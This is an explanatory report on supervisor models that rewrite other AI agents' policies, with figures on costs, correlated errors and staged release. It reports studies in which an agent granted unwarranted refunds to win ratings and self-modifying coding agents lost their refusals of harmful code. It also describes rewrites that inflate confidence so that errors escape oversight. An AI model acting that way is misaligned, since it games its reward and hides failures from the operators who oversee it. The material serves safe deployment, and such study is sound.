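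Across four tasks, such as packing a pencil box and stacking rings, retraining the task policy raised success from 23.8% to 77.5%. Adding the recovery policy raised it to 87.5%, but that gain is only eight successes in 80 trials and could be due to chance. On one task, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. With so few attempts, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be as high as 35%.

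Success rates don't show how much time and money supervision took. In a later 14-minute session on Liu and colleagues' four workstations, human control took up about six minutes, or 11% of the workstations' combined time, and the monitoring model's fees were extra. *EgoSteer* (2026) reports that success rose from 22.5% to 62.5% after 8.3 hours of DAgger rounds. Return on human effort, a measure that Hoque and colleagues introduced for robot fleets, accounts for the supervisor's time.

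*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) uses that measure to study supervisors who correct the same situation differently. If half of the demonstrations pass above an obstacle and half below, a policy that averages them will do neither. In a simulated maze, such a policy stopped at the fork in all 100 trials. *IIFL* instead uses a model that can represent several good actions at once. In a simulated cube-stacking task with four differing supervisors, this model achieved 3.4 times the return on human effort of a conventional policy that also learned from interventions. A fleet with several supervisors therefore needs either such a model or supervisors who agree on one way to handle each situation.

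Retraining can be fast and easily reversible if the original weights stay fixed. *FlowDAgger* (2026) adapts a robot's policy without modifying the large model underneath, so removing the adaptation should restore the old behaviour. Ten corrections raised success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%, compared with 63% for ordinary retraining of the whole model. FlowDAgger did at least as well as ordinary retraining on seven of eight tasks.

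A falling intervention rate can indicate when to stop collecting corrections, as *DeMaVLA* (2026) suggests for robots that fold clothes. In real-world tests in *RoboPrompt* (2026), success rose over successive rounds while human steering fell or stayed about the same. An operator should check the success rate as well as the intervention rate, because interventions also fall when a supervisor stops noticing failures.

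### Rewriting instructions and notes

Executors that are language models also follow written instructions, which another model can edit without any retraining. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, turn this into a systematic search:

1. The search starts with a pool that contains only the original instructions.
2. It picks one version from the pool and runs it on three training examples, recording the executor's reasoning, its use of tools, the scores and any error messages.
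3. A model reads this record, works out what went wrong and writes new instructions.
4. The executor tries the same three examples again. If the average score improves, the new version joins the pool and gets a score on every validation example.
5. When the budget for runs is used up, the search returns the version with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA chooses which version to edit from those that have the best score on at least one validation example, favouring those that lead on many. Later versions can therefore build on one that is mediocre overall but solves one awkward kind of case. On four tasks, this selection rule gained 12.4 points on average, while always editing the overall best version gained 6.1.

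The table compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights.

| Test | Qwen3 8B, original | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, original | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
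| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

GEPA needed about 3,900 runs per test on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Its largest gains came on tasks where the original instructions didn't explain how to do the work. On HotpotQA, for example, one model reads a summary of the first document and writes a search query for the next. The original instructions just told it to produce a query, while the rewritten ones explain that the query should look for what is still missing. If the summary gives the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

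The editor cost little to run. Each test needed only 21 to 92 calls to it, and all the GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. Most of the runs were used for validation. The editor did not have to be a stronger model, since Qwen3 8B could improve its own instructions. Those instructions, unchanged, also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. A more capable editor might do better, and with so few calls it would be affordable even at a much higher price.

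GEPA needs a way to score each attempt, and its tests used known answers or automatic checks. A fleet could score attempts against the supervisor's answers to escalated cases, but 5% of those answers are wrong in the worked example. The scored tasks should also include some that the executors already handle well, so that the search rejects instructions that improve results on hard cases but worsen them on easy ones.

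People can read the new instructions but may not foresee their effect. When Agrawal and colleagues ran the search in reverse to find harmful instructions, the search added harmless-looking trivia about honey and the Nile. With these instructions, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model gave a placeholder instead of its answer.

Executors can also share notes. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes teams of coding agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The agents maintain a folder called the Field Guide, whose index is added to every agent's instructions at startup. They are supposed to record whatever surprised them, so that later agents don't have to rediscover it. A line limit keeps the index short, but cutting it to fit can lose useful detail. Lin calls the results promising but doesn't measure how much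 the guide contributed.

His figures for the whole system show why an operator should include the supervisor's cost. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 planned the work and the cheaper Composer 2.5 carried it out, for a total of $1,339. Composer used the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411, so the planner accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

### Writing scripts that run without the supervisor

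When a task follows the same steps each time, the supervisor can write a script that does it without a model. If an agent downloads a report from a website in ten steps, with one model call per step, repeating the task 500 times takes 5,000 calls. Writing the script takes a few calls, and running it takes none until the website changes and the script needs repair.

In *Agentic Compilation* (2026), a model writes such a workflow as a structured list of steps, and a small, purpose-built program carries them out. The list is easier to install than ordinary code, which may need particular software on every machine. Saved notes about a routine also shorten the work, but a model still has to read and act on them every time.

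Models are good at writing short browser scripts. In *MacroBench* (2025), four models wrote scripts for web tasks and could retry up to twice after seeing what had gone wrong. The benchmark checked the results in the web pages and databases, and 91.3% of 2,636 attempts succeeded. GPT-4o-Mini, a small model, had the highest success rate, at 96.8%. The fleet's owner may therefore not need the expensive supervisor for simple scripts.

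Repairs are less dependable. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) studied a group of models that write and fix test scripts for a web application. One set of scripts passed after a single repair. But in a sequence of 113 reports, the planning model kept producing valid plans while the coding model turned none of them into a runnable script. A limit on the number of attempts would have stopped the spending much earlier. According to the study, a model without an independent check of correctness also can't reliably tell a real repair from one that only appears to pass.

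Scripts can also handle part of a task. Liu and colleagues had a coding agent practise in a simulated copy of each robot's workstation and write a recovery program for each failure it met. On two simulation benchmarks, a robot policy with these programs succeeded in 78.8% and 64.9% of trials. Versions of the same policy without them had published success rates of 33.5% and 36.0%, though differences in training may explain some of the gap. On the real robots, trained recovery policies replaced the programs.

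Saving scripts for reuse brings a smaller gain when each task is different. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents rewrote nearly identical scripts in up to 68% of tasks. This duplication accounted for at most 9.6% of the cost, so reuse could save no more than that.

### Changing the escalation rule

The supervisor can also change which cases reach it without improving the executors' work. Suppose that results scored 0.85 are right 97% of the time for standard invoices but only 80% of the time for foreign ones. With a threshold of 0.90, the executors escalate both, though only the foreign invoices are worth escalating. A lower threshold for standard invoices would prevent the needless escalations. If results scored 0.95 were right only 85% of the time for foreign invoices, the threshold for those invoices should rise above 0.95.

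In Sowietzki and colleagues' experiment with Gemini models, replacing the coordinating model's own judgement with a learned rule raised the total cost, including the adviser's fees, by 40%. But the system completed so many more software repairs that the cost per repair fell by 14%.

In Liu and colleagues' system, the escalation rule is partly a list of the problems that the recovery policy has learned to fix. When a new kind of problem comes up, a person demonstrates how to fix it, and the demonstration becomes a training example. After the recovery policy has trained on that example, the problem is added to the list, and the robot tries to fix it alone next time. Automating the addition of problems to the list is still future work. If a problem is added too early, the system limits the harm by setting a time limit on the robot's attempt and returning to human help if it fails.

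Any other rewrite can make the old rule wrong, so the operator should recalibrate the scores and check the threshold after each rewrite. Once the executors can handle the easiest cases they used to escalate, the supervisor gets only the harder ones, so its accuracy may also fall.

### When a rewrite repays its cost

Suppose 60 of the fleet's 600 escalations an hour involve payments that cover several invoices. The supervisor writes a script that adds up combinations of the customer's unpaid invoices. If exactly one combination equals the payment, the executor records the match. Otherwise, it escalates the case as before.

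Let h be the share of these cases that the script settles and r its accuracy on them. For each case the script settles, the owner saves the escalation fee g but replaces the supervisor's accuracy q with r. The average saving per case, including those that still need the supervisor, is

h × (g + (r − q)L).

In this invented example, the script settles 80% of cases and is right on 98% of those. Running it costs practically nothing, so with q at 0.95, the saving is 0.80 × ($0.10 + 0.03 × $2), or 12.8 cents per case.

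| One-off cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supervisor studies past cases, then writes and repairs the script | $10 |
| A person checks 200 of the script's matches | $100 |
| A programmer reviews the code | $50 |
| Total | $160 |

The rewrite recovers its cost after $160/$0.128 = 1,250 cases, which arrive in about 21 hours. Counting only the supervisor's $10 would give 78 cases, but that leaves out the cost of testing the script. After the first day, the rewrite saves $7.68 an hour. It also removes 48 escalations an hour, which cuts the mean wait with four supervisors from 20 seconds to about 12.

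If such payments arrived only twice a day, repaying the $160 would take 625 days, and the work would probably change before then. A note in the executors' instructions would be cheaper to write, but the executors would have to read it on every task. Reading a 200-token note would cost $2.88 a day at 6,000 tasks an hour and 10 cents per million tokens. Even if the note worked as well as the script, it would save only 26 cents a day. For a problem this rare, the owner should let the executors keep escalating.

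The script's accuracy matters more than the number of escalations it removes. At 90% accuracy, the script saves nothing, because that is the fleet's threshold, where keeping a case costs as much as escalating it. At 85%, it would lose $4.80 an hour, even though it would still remove 48 escalations. If the check of 200 matches found four errors, the script's true accuracy would probably be between 95% and 99%, which is above the threshold.

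## How failures spread through rewritten policies

Even if the script for payments that cover several invoices got every match wrong, the fleet would make at most 60 extra errors an hour, because only 60 such payments arrive in that time. A faulty change to the instructions that all 200 executors follow could spoil all 6,000 tasks in an hour. The damage also depends on how long the fault lasts, and some bad rewrites last a long time because they remove the signs of trouble an operator would normally notice.

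### One fault in every executor

Suppose a fleet of executors handles 6,000 tasks an hour, and each task has an independent 1% chance of failing. The fleet then averages 60 errors an hour, with between 40 and 80 in about 99% of hours. Now suppose the executors are otherwise perfect, but their supervisor has just issued a rewritten policy with a 1% chance of making them fail every task. The expected number of errors in the first hour is still 60, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 6,000.

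Engineers call this a common-cause failure because many parts fail together through a shared fault. If each error costs $2, 6,000 errors an hour cost $12,000, or $96,000 over eight hours if nobody notices. A run of successful rewrites offers little reassurance. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of total failure, there is still a 60% chance that 50 in a row will succeed, and a 63% chance that at least one in 100 will fail.

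Escalation can't contain a fault this large. If the executors detected that they were failing, they would escalate 6,000 cases an hour to supervisors that can handle 720. If their confidence stayed high, nothing unusual would reach the supervisors.

Estimates of a team's reliability often leave out the possibility that many workers make the same error. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives limits on how errors multiply in a team of agents, assuming that workers err independently and that a central checker catches each error at about the same rate. A checker that catches 80% of unrelated errors would miss 1,200 out of 6,000, but if all 6,000 were copies of one error, it might catch all of them or none.

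A total failure is easy to notice, but a rewrite that spoils only 5% of tasks could go unnoticed for a week. At $600 an hour, it would then cost about $100,000, more than eight hours of total failure. These figures are for a hypothetical fleet and don't indicate how often real rewrites fail.

Scripts can spread a fault further when executors reuse them for tasks they were not written for. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, while the second posed a security risk. Depending on the model, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used a sound tool carelessly. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details such as names and phone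 numbers in customer records. When it later used the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues designed the tasks to expose such flaws, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

### Fewer escalations and more errors

A rewrite can make executors more confident without making them more accurate. At its threshold of 0.90, the fleet escalates 600 tasks an hour, half of which the executors would have got wrong. If a rewrite lifts the scores of a random 300 of these tasks above the threshold, the executors keep them and get 150 wrong, so silent errors rise from 300 to 450. The supervisor's errors fall from 30 to 15 because it handles half as many cases. Total errors rise from 330 to 465 an hour. The owner saves $30 in escalation fees but loses $270 to the extra errors.

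The table compares this with a good rewrite, which teaches the executors to get 98% of the same 300 tasks right.

| Each hour | Before | Good rewrite | Rewrite that only raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Mean wait with four supervisors | 20 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Supervisor's errors | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Silent errors | 300 | 306 | 450 |
| Total cost | $720 | $672 | $960 |

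The first three rows are the easiest to measure, and they are identical for the two rewrites. Fees fall, the queue shortens and the supervisor makes fewer mistakes, as an operator would expect if the executors had learned something. The rewrites differ only in the error rate on tasks the executors keep, which rises from 5.6% to 7.9% after the bad rewrite and falls slightly after the good one.

Suppose the owner scores the supervisor on how far its rewrites reduce the escalation rate. The two rewrites earn the same score, but the bad one is much easier to produce. It might need only a sentence telling executors to trust their first answer, while the good one requires finding out what they do wrong. A search that tries many versions and keeps the one with the fewest escalations could therefore unintentionally select a rewrite that makes executors overconfident. Subtracting points for errors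 doesn't help if the owner counts only errors in escalated cases, since those halve too.

The evidence for this path is indirect. In Shaikh's simulation of failing attempts that look like successes, accuracy and escalations fell together, but no supervisor had rewritten anything. The closest example of a misleading reward comes from Shao and colleagues, who simulated a customer-service agent that kept notes on its past cases and ratings. They tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe answers rose sharply. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to use refunds to earn high ratings. This agent changed its own notes and was rewarded by customer ratings, but it resembles a supervisor in that its score left out a cost, in this case the company's money.

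### Scores that no longer fit the policy

Even a rewrite that improves the executors' work can make their scores misleading, because the operator fitted the threshold to scores from the old policy. Retraining changes the token probabilities, and new instructions can change how executors state their confidence. A trained predictor of success has learned the old executor's typical mistakes. The guarantee behind a conformal prediction set also no longer holds, because the operator calculated the cut-off from the old model's probabilities.

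A rewrite can shift the scores in either direction. If it lowered every score by 0.10, almost every task would fall below the 0.90 threshold, and the operator would soon notice the extra escalations. If it raised every score by 0.10, fewer tasks would be escalated and the errors would go unseen.

Shaikh proves a limit on how much inaccurate scores can cost. If the executors use the threshold from the cost rule, the average extra cost per task is at most

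L × (average gap between the score and the true chance of success).

With L at $2 and an average gap of 5 points, the fleet loses at most 10 cents a task, or $600 an hour. The actual loss is usually smaller, because a gap matters only when it changes the decision. A task with a true chance of success of 0.60 and a score of 0.72 still correctly goes to the supervisor. A task with a true chance of 0.80 and a score of 0.92 stays with the executor at an expected cost of 40 cents, although escalating it would cost only 20 cents.

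The limit holds only at the threshold where keeping a case costs the same as escalating it. Rewriting the policy can move that threshold by leaving the supervisor with harder cases. If the supervisor's accuracy on those cases fell to 80%, the threshold should drop from 0.90 to 0.75, even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

Shaikh recommends measuring the quality of the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Comparing average confidence with average success would miss a rewrite that made executors give every task the same score, equal to their average success rate. The Brier score would get worse because the confidence scores would no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. Shaikh relies on mathematics and simulation, and did not compare a real executor's scores before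 and after a rewrite.

### Notes that lose their detail

When a model repeatedly rewrites its executors' notes, it can delete useful knowledge by accident. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and reports a case on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email and file storage. The model rewrote all of its notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

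One rewrite removed more than 99% of the notes. In a fleet that shares its notes, every executor would lose the same exceptions and warnings at its next task. This was a single case, and such a collapse is not inevitable. In the main experiments, the same note-taking method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 51.9.

Instructions can also lose detail without a sudden collapse. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work on instructions for generating software tests, in which repeated optimisation kept producing nearly identical, generic requests for unit tests. Such instructions are short and look sensible, but they omit the specific knowledge that made earlier versions useful and can carry over faults from the starting text.

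Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called ACE, keeps the notes as a list of separate items, such as a useful strategy or a common mistake. Each item has an identifier and two counters, which record how often it helped and how often it did harm. The method updates the list in four steps:

1. A model attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it.
2. A second role, filled by the same model, studies the attempt and extracts lessons.
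3. A third role turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items.
4. Ordinary code merges these into the list, and a separate step removes items that duplicate one another.

No model rewrites the whole list, so one bad summary cannot erase it. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA, which rewrites instructions as a whole, reached 46.4. ACE also needed fewer runs than GEPA (357 compared with 1,434), partly because it did not test each new version on validation examples. Those tests might have caught a harmful change.

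Longer notes are not always better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that questions like those in HotpotQA need only brief, general instructions, and GEPA made one of its largest gains on that benchmark. Separate items make the most sense for work with many exceptions and tools. They don't prevent the supervisor from adding a false lesson, which ACE would preserve just as it would a true one.

### Mistakes the supervisor taught

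A supervisor can't be relied on to catch a mistake that it wrote into the executors' instructions. Suppose it adds a rule to convert foreign invoices at the exchange rate on the invoice date, when the contracts specify the payment date. Previously, some executors used the payment date, and the disagreement might have led someone to check. Now they all use the invoice date, and the supervisor approves the results because it makes the same mistake.

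A rewrite can reduce the executors' mistakes while making more of them undetectable by comparison with the supervisor, as an extreme example shows. Suppose the executors get 100 answers wrong, and the supervisor would have got 30 of those wrong too. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 30 questions, comparing their answers reveals 82 mistakes and misses 18. A rewrite then teaches the executors to answer exactly as the supervisor would. They now get only 30 of the questions wrong, but the comparison misses all 30 mistakes.

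#### Different models, similar errors

Even models that have never taught one another make many of the same mistakes. The 60% agreement in this example matches what Kim and colleagues found across 71 models. They also studied 349 models on questions with up to ten choices. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. One such pair, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

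In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Switching to a smaller Qwen model produced different errors, but switching to another model family did not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models' errors also coincide with those of another type of automated judge, so combining the two in a cascade gained little.

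Adding more judges is a weak remedy when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts n judges with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten correlated judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, in line with the paper's own estimate, and even a hundred would provide less than five independent ones. In the paper, ignoring the correlation changed the result in up to 28% of comparisons, making one system look significantly better when the evidence did not support that. An operator who uses a panel of models to compare an old policy with a new one could make the same mistake.

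*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked other agents' work, on average only 16% of their errors overlapped in research tasks and 21% in programming tasks. These results are consistent with the higher figures, which cover only cases where both models are wrong. Two models may seldom fail on the same case but still tend to give the same wrong answer when they do.

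A second reviewer can therefore help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and writing by a Claude model, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by the Claude model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer, because the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. A weaker outside model did no better than the Claude model. Song could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews. The results for planted errors may also not apply to errors that follow from a model's own beliefs, which the model may be worse at finding.

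#### What students copy from teachers

Retraining an executor on a supervisor's output can pass on specific mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, an error their students almost never made. Each student then wrote its own lists, and the teacher guided its training token by token. Training the student towards the tokens the teacher would have chosen raised its error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. When the teacher instead graded the tokens the student had chosen, the rate rose by less than 0.05 percentage points.

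The second method protects the student because it adjusts each choice roughly in proportion to how often the student already makes it, so it barely changes how often the student makes a very rare error. Even so, three of eight Qwen students adopted the error over 210 steps. Students that made it in as few as 0.11% of outputs at the start adopted it within 42 steps.

This kind of error can also pass a standard test. Many evaluations have the model choose the most likely token every time, and with that setting the Qwen students' lists looked correct. The error appeared when the students sampled with some randomness, as executors often do in real use. An operator should therefore test a retrained executor with the settings it will use in deployment.

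Learning from a teacher is usually still worthwhile. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small models to classify particle collisions, with and without a larger teacher. In all 30 student-teacher pairings, the student trained with the teacher repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the student trained without it, but teaching removed many more mistakes than it added. Classifying particle collisions is very different from office work, but the combination of fewer errors and more shared ones matches the example of the 100 wrong answers.

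A supervisor may also overrate students trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of students on answers from two different models, then had both models compare the students' answers. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the teachers, each judge gave its own student a win rate 24% to 28% higher, in relative terms, than the two judges' average for that student. The difference was 16% to 22% with Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5, but close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the bias was strongest for the smallest students, possibly because they learn mainly a teacher's style and format. Operators are also most likely to use small students as executors.

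#### Subliminal learning

Training can even transmit traits that are not visible in the examples, an effect called subliminal learning. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They discard any example that might be connected to the trait and use the rest to train a student that starts from the same base model as the teacher. Afterwards, the student may name the cat as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up related traits.

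In a fleet, then, reading the supervisor's training examples may not reveal everything the executors will learn from them. The risk seems greatest when the supervisor and executors share a base model, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent in that case. Transfer between different models is possible when the training prompts cover many subjects. How the operator retrains the executors may also matter, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. This evidence is only an analogy for inherited blind spots, because a love of cats is very different from a habit of misreading invoices.

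### Rewrites fitted to the hard cases

The supervisor learns about the executors' work mainly from the tasks they escalate. These are the hardest 10% of the fleet's tasks, and a policy rewrite that helps with them may worsen performance on the other 90%.

Suppose a rewrite lets the executors correctly complete 60 of the 600 tasks they used to escalate. Each escalation costs 20 cents on average, including the supervisor's errors, so this saves $12 an hour. If the same rewrite lowers accuracy on the 5,400 routine tasks by one percentage point, it adds 54 silent errors, which cost $108. The savings cover at most six added errors, an accuracy drop of about 0.1 points. A test run only on escalated cases would show the savings but not the added errors.

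The problem gets worse in the next round because the executors are confident in their new mistakes and don't escalate them. The supervisor therefore gets no examples it could use to correct those mistakes, and it may base another rewrite on an equally unrepresentative set of cases.

Shao and colleagues found that agents that learn from one kind of work can get worse at another. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software repairs, none of which called for harmful code, and summarised the strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code and produced such code for 0.6%. With its summaries, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%.

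Refusals fell similarly, from 36.3% to 5.6%, in a system that optimised its own sequence of steps for programming tasks. The new sequence made three attempts and selected the best, but it tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous. An operator who read only the steps would probably have approved them.

Models that trained on tasks they had written themselves became steadily less safe over 200 steps, while the customer-service agent changed abruptly, so there won't always be a gradual decline to give warning. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original level. All these agents modified themselves, so the evidence applies only by analogy to a supervisor that rewrites its executors' policies.

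Reliable feedback makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on two financial benchmarks while it updated its notes after each question. With correct answers to learn from, its accuracy at labelling terms in financial reports rose from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without them, it fell to 67.3%. On financial calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% even without correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that ACE stayed above its starting accuracy when they deliberately added bad lessons, unless every update was harmful. A few bad rewrites therefore don't necessarily ruin a policy, at least when good ones outnumber them.

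The executor's errors can also spread to the supervisor. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher model continue 85 of a student model's flawed attempts at problems the teacher could usually solve alone. As the teacher received more of each attempt, the share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended with the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. If an operator trained the student on such continuations, the student would relearn its own mistakes from the teacher.

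The teacher could still point out errors in the flawed attempts. Its criticisms were about as likely to be right in long attempts as in short ones, though the test did not measure how many errors it missed. A supervisor that prepares training examples should therefore criticise the executor's attempt or solve the problem from the beginning, rather than continue from where the executor stopped.

### When central coordination contains errors

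A central supervisor can also stop errors from spreading. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 experiments, giving each arrangement a similar amount of computation. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their results. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.

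| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Central coordinator, with some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

An amplification of 17.2 is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures cause. It does not mean that 17 times as many tasks failed. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other differences between the arrangements, amplification did not significantly predict performance.

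The benefit of checking is clearer in factual errors. Teams whose agents or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Centralised teams also solved 63.1% of the financial tasks, against 34.9% for single agents. But in a planning game where each step depended on the last, central coordination cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, because dividing the work took effort without making the task easier.

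These coordinators checked each piece of work but did not rewrite the other agents' policies, so the results support using a supervisor to review cases, especially when the work divides into separate parts. They are weaker evidence for letting the same supervisor rewrite policies, because a coordinator that taught every agent the same wrong exchange-rate rule would probably approve their results.

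## Testing, releasing and reversing a policy rewrite

An operator can limit the damage from bad rewrites by trying every new policy on a few executors first and keeping the old one ready to restore. Large software companies release most of their code this way, but two serious outages in 2025 began with faulty data that went to every machine without a trial.

### Changes that reached every machine

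Both outages came from faulty updates to ordinary software, not from a model rewriting a policy, so they are only analogies. They are still informative because both companies published detailed accounts of how their update spread.

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud and services such as Gmail began failing around the world. Google (2025) attributes the outage to an invalid automated update to quotas, the limits on how much of a service each customer can use. According to the company's full report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added quota-checking code two weeks before the outage, releasing it region by region. The staged release did not reveal the fault because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. When that change came, it contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the quota-checking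 program crashed in every region.

The new code had no error handling for blank fields and no feature flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn it on gradually. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Most regions recovered within two hours, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs all contacted the same database and overloaded it.

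Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), an automated query ran every five minutes to generate a file for its bot-detection model, and the company sent each new file to its whole network. A change to database permissions made the query return duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. Cloudflare had not checked its own files as strictly as it checks customers' data.

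For a while, good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored an older file about three hours after the first errors. Machines running older software did not crash, but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots would have turned away real people. Meaningless scores are a greater concern for a fleet owner than crashes, because an executor that produces them keeps working and the fault is harder to notice.

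Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company released software in stages and reversed it automatically if something went wrong, but a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds. A fleet owner could easily make the same mistake by reviewing scripts carefully while letting the supervisor's edits to written instructions go straight to every executor.

### The release procedure

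Each step guards against a different way for a rewrite to go wrong.

1. **Save the old policy** together with its threshold and the calibration of its scores. A threshold fitted to one policy may be wrong for another.
2. **Test the rewrite on routine cases as well as escalated ones.** A fix for hard cases can spoil easy ones.
3. **Have something other than the supervisor judge the results,** such as automatic tests or a person. The supervisor may not recognise mistakes that it wrote into the policy.
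4. **Release the rewrite to a few executors,** with the old escalation rule still in force. A fault then affects few tasks.
5. **Compare them with the rest of the fleet over the same hours.** If the work gets harder, it gets harder for both groups.
6. **Refit the threshold** to the new policy's scores, and release that change separately.
7. **Widen the release in steps.** Some faults appear only with unusual customers or at busy times.
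8. **Keep the old policy on every executor,** so that going back takes seconds.

Several recent papers describe similar steps for testing and releasing policies that models write. In *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in commercial use, the system runs each new version through the same simulated test, inspects the resulting conversations, and then compares the new version with the current one on live work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the operator to decide before the live trial what would stop it and who may stop it. *OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) activates a new policy only between tasks, so that each result comes from a single version. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) allows automatic release only for changes that are easy to undo, such as edits to instructions and tools.

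### Testing before release

A series of rewrites can go badly wrong partway through. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) let a system repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions, tools and supporting code. The agent solved 34 of 80 training tasks at the start, 6 after the fourth round and 43 after the fifth. The collapse happened because a fault in the code that builds messages for the model broke many unrelated tasks at once. Another run reached 47.3% on unseen tasks but ended at 0%, so an owner who had saved only the latest version would have lost the good one.

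The test cases should represent all of the fleet's work. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses three sets to test updates to the rules for what an agent may do: fixed cases with clear answers, difficult or hostile cases, and a sample of live traffic. The fixed cases allow versions to be compared, and the live sample keeps the test up to date.

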